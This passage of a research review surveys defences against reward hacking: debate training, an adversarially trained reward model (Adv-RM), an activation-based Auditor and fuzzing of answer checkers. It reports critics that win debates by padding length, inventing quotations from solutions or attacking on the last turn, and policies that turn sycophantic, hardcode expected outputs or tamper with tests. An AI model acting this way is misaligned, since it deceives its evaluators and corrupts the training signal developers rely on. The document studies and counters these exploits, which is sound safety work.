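Kenton and colleagues conclude from this last result that the critic must train alongside the solver. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for debate training and found that critiques improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well added little. Best-of-n only selects among answers the starting policy already writes, so it may not produce the new exploits that would require an improving critic.

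*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped reliably only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judge's general ability did not predict whether debate helped.

Even that advantage may not be enough. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong with reasonable accuracy, but it improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

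### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic earns the same reward for inventing an error as for finding one. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that, in early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits.

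Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the debate. Against the weakened judge, it routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A short limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

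Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this in a similar experiment. Their solver became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more of its correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

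| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | harder, with room to improve | MATH, mostly within the policy's ability |
| Length limit | 50–150 words per critique, with separate private reasoning | 768 tokens per turn |
| Last turn before the verdict | critic, or solver if it can reply | critic |
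| Judge's accuracy | mostly stable | fell |
| Solver's accuracy | rose and levelled off | rose |

The critic had the same incentive in both experiments and also spoke last in Kenton's main one, so neither factor can explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. If most solutions are correct, a critic can seldom win by finding a real mistake, and its best strategy is to mislead the judge. The 768-token limit on reasoning may also have made real mistakes harder to find.

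Differences in the critic's length limit and the judge's strength probably mattered too. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, and Kenton's own critic came to control the judge's decisions when its length was unlimited. Wells and colleagues also found that the problem developed more slowly with the Qwen judge, just as Kenton's critic was less deceptive toward the stronger version of its judge. But the two experiments differ in all these respects, and Wells and colleagues report only one random seed, so the main cause can't be identified from the comparison.

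Their solver could keep improving even when a critic made the judge harsher toward every solution, because subtracting the group's average reward cancels much of that effect. Their results therefore cast more doubt on whether debate keeps a judge accurate than on whether it improves the solver.

### Attacking a reward model and retraining it

An alternative is to train the opponent before the policy, collect the bad answers it finds, and use them to repair the judge. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a method called Adv-RM. They trained an attacker to write answers that a target reward model, R₁, scored highly and a second reward model, R₂, scored poorly:

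attack reward = R₁ − λR₂

The formula applies only if R₁ scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt; otherwise the attacker receives a large penalty. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12 so that the attacker would look for answers that the second model scored as bad rather than merely less good. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model earns 21, while one that scores 1 from both earns −9.

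The researchers attacked three leading reward models and had people compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse. In the comparison condition, the researchers simply trained a policy against the reward model for three times as long as the policy took to reach its best performance.

| Reward model | Prolonged ordinary training | Attacker | Example of what the attacker found |
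|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | answers without punctuation |

These reward models therefore had serious flaws that ordinary policies mostly did not exploit, even after long training. Unlike an ordinary policy, the attacker had a second reward model steering it toward bad answers.

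Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attack, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike.

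New policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. In a setting with a gold reward model, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main gain was again stability. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

This is a stronger test than the fixed set of bad answers that Zhao and colleagues used on their hardened master-key judge, because each new policy could adapt to the repaired reward model throughout its training run. The reward model stayed fixed, however, so a longer run might still have found another flaw. The attacker also cannot find flaws that both reward models share, because it looks for answers on which they disagree.

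The attacks also provide evidence about pessimistic rewards, which penalize answers whose value is uncertain. Disagreement between the reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. A penalty for disagreement could therefore discourage extreme exploits, but it would mostly add noise when the policy is behaving normally.

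### A detector inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a detector, called the Auditor, to recognize exploits. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a language model rewarded for scoring highly and for evading the Auditor. The two take turns training, and the Auditor also trains on earlier exploits it had missed so that it doesn't forget them.

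When the real policy trains, the Auditor adjusts its reward:

adjusted reward = R · A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how strongly doubt about an answer reduces its reward. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, A averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

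The researchers tried to reduce three kinds of hacking: sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees; excessive length; and code gaming, in which the policy writes the expected outputs into its program or tampers with the tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length, tokens | Code gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
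|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO, no defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking the most without making the policy worse at programming. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits, so the benefit didn't come only from the Hacker's data.

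But the Auditor stayed frozen while the final policy trained. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain effective because the Hacker had already tried hard to evade it. In effect, though, the final policy faced a new fixed judge with two parts, and it could still adapt to the Auditor because any answer that raised A also raised its reward. Even with this defence, code gaming was almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

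A trained opponent would probably catch fewer exploits of a kind it wasn't trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect excessive length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When code gaming appeared only in training or only in the test, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing.

Updating the detector throughout training might help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a new exploit that neither corrects. It recommends anchoring the process to outside preferences or keeping the policy and evaluator in strict competition.

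### Testing a judge before training

Software developers often look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to the programs that check answers in reinforcement learning. Ray generated wrong answers by altering correct ones and ran each through both a faulty checker and a stricter version. An answer that only the faulty checker accepts is a potential exploit and points to the rule that needs fixing.

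Ray deliberately built faults into the checkers. For instance, one mathematics checker took the first number in the response as the answer. The faulty checkers accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of wrong requests to software tools and 56 percent of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer removed most of the errors.

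A simple search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and within four queries in all 100. The search chose from a fixed list of prepared answers, so these results don't show how soon a language model would write an exploit. Ray also simulated training with an algorithm that learned which of the mathematics answers to choose. The algorithm earned 97 percent of the possible reward, but only 17 percent of its answers passed the strict checker. No language model was trained against either version of the checkers, so the repairs remain untested against a policy that keeps adapting.

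Fuzzing an AI judge is harder because the developer usually has no stricter judge to compare it with. The Evaluator Stress Test avoids this problem by altering superficial features of an answer, such as its formatting, and checking whether the score changes more than the content justifies. Such a change suggests that a policy could gain reward through presentation alone.

The project behind this test began with a different detector. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six automatic detectors and applied them to agents that played video games, navigated grids or controlled simulated robots. In 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the system caught 81.7 percent of those that involved hacking, and 78.4 percent of the episodes it flagged were hacked. These figures don't carry over to AI judges, partly because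 two of the detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which a developer who relies on an AI judge usually can't measure. The agents also received no reward for evading the detectors in this test. Shihab and colleagues list adaptation by the agents among the reasons their countermeasures would be harder to use in practice.

Finding and removing many errors before training doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Wrong the Same Way* compared pairs of repairs that removed the same number of a verifier's errors and found that the resulting policies could differ by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. Which errors remain may matter more than how many. For example, when Lyu and colleagues banned the first exploit a policy had found, the policy soon moved to another.
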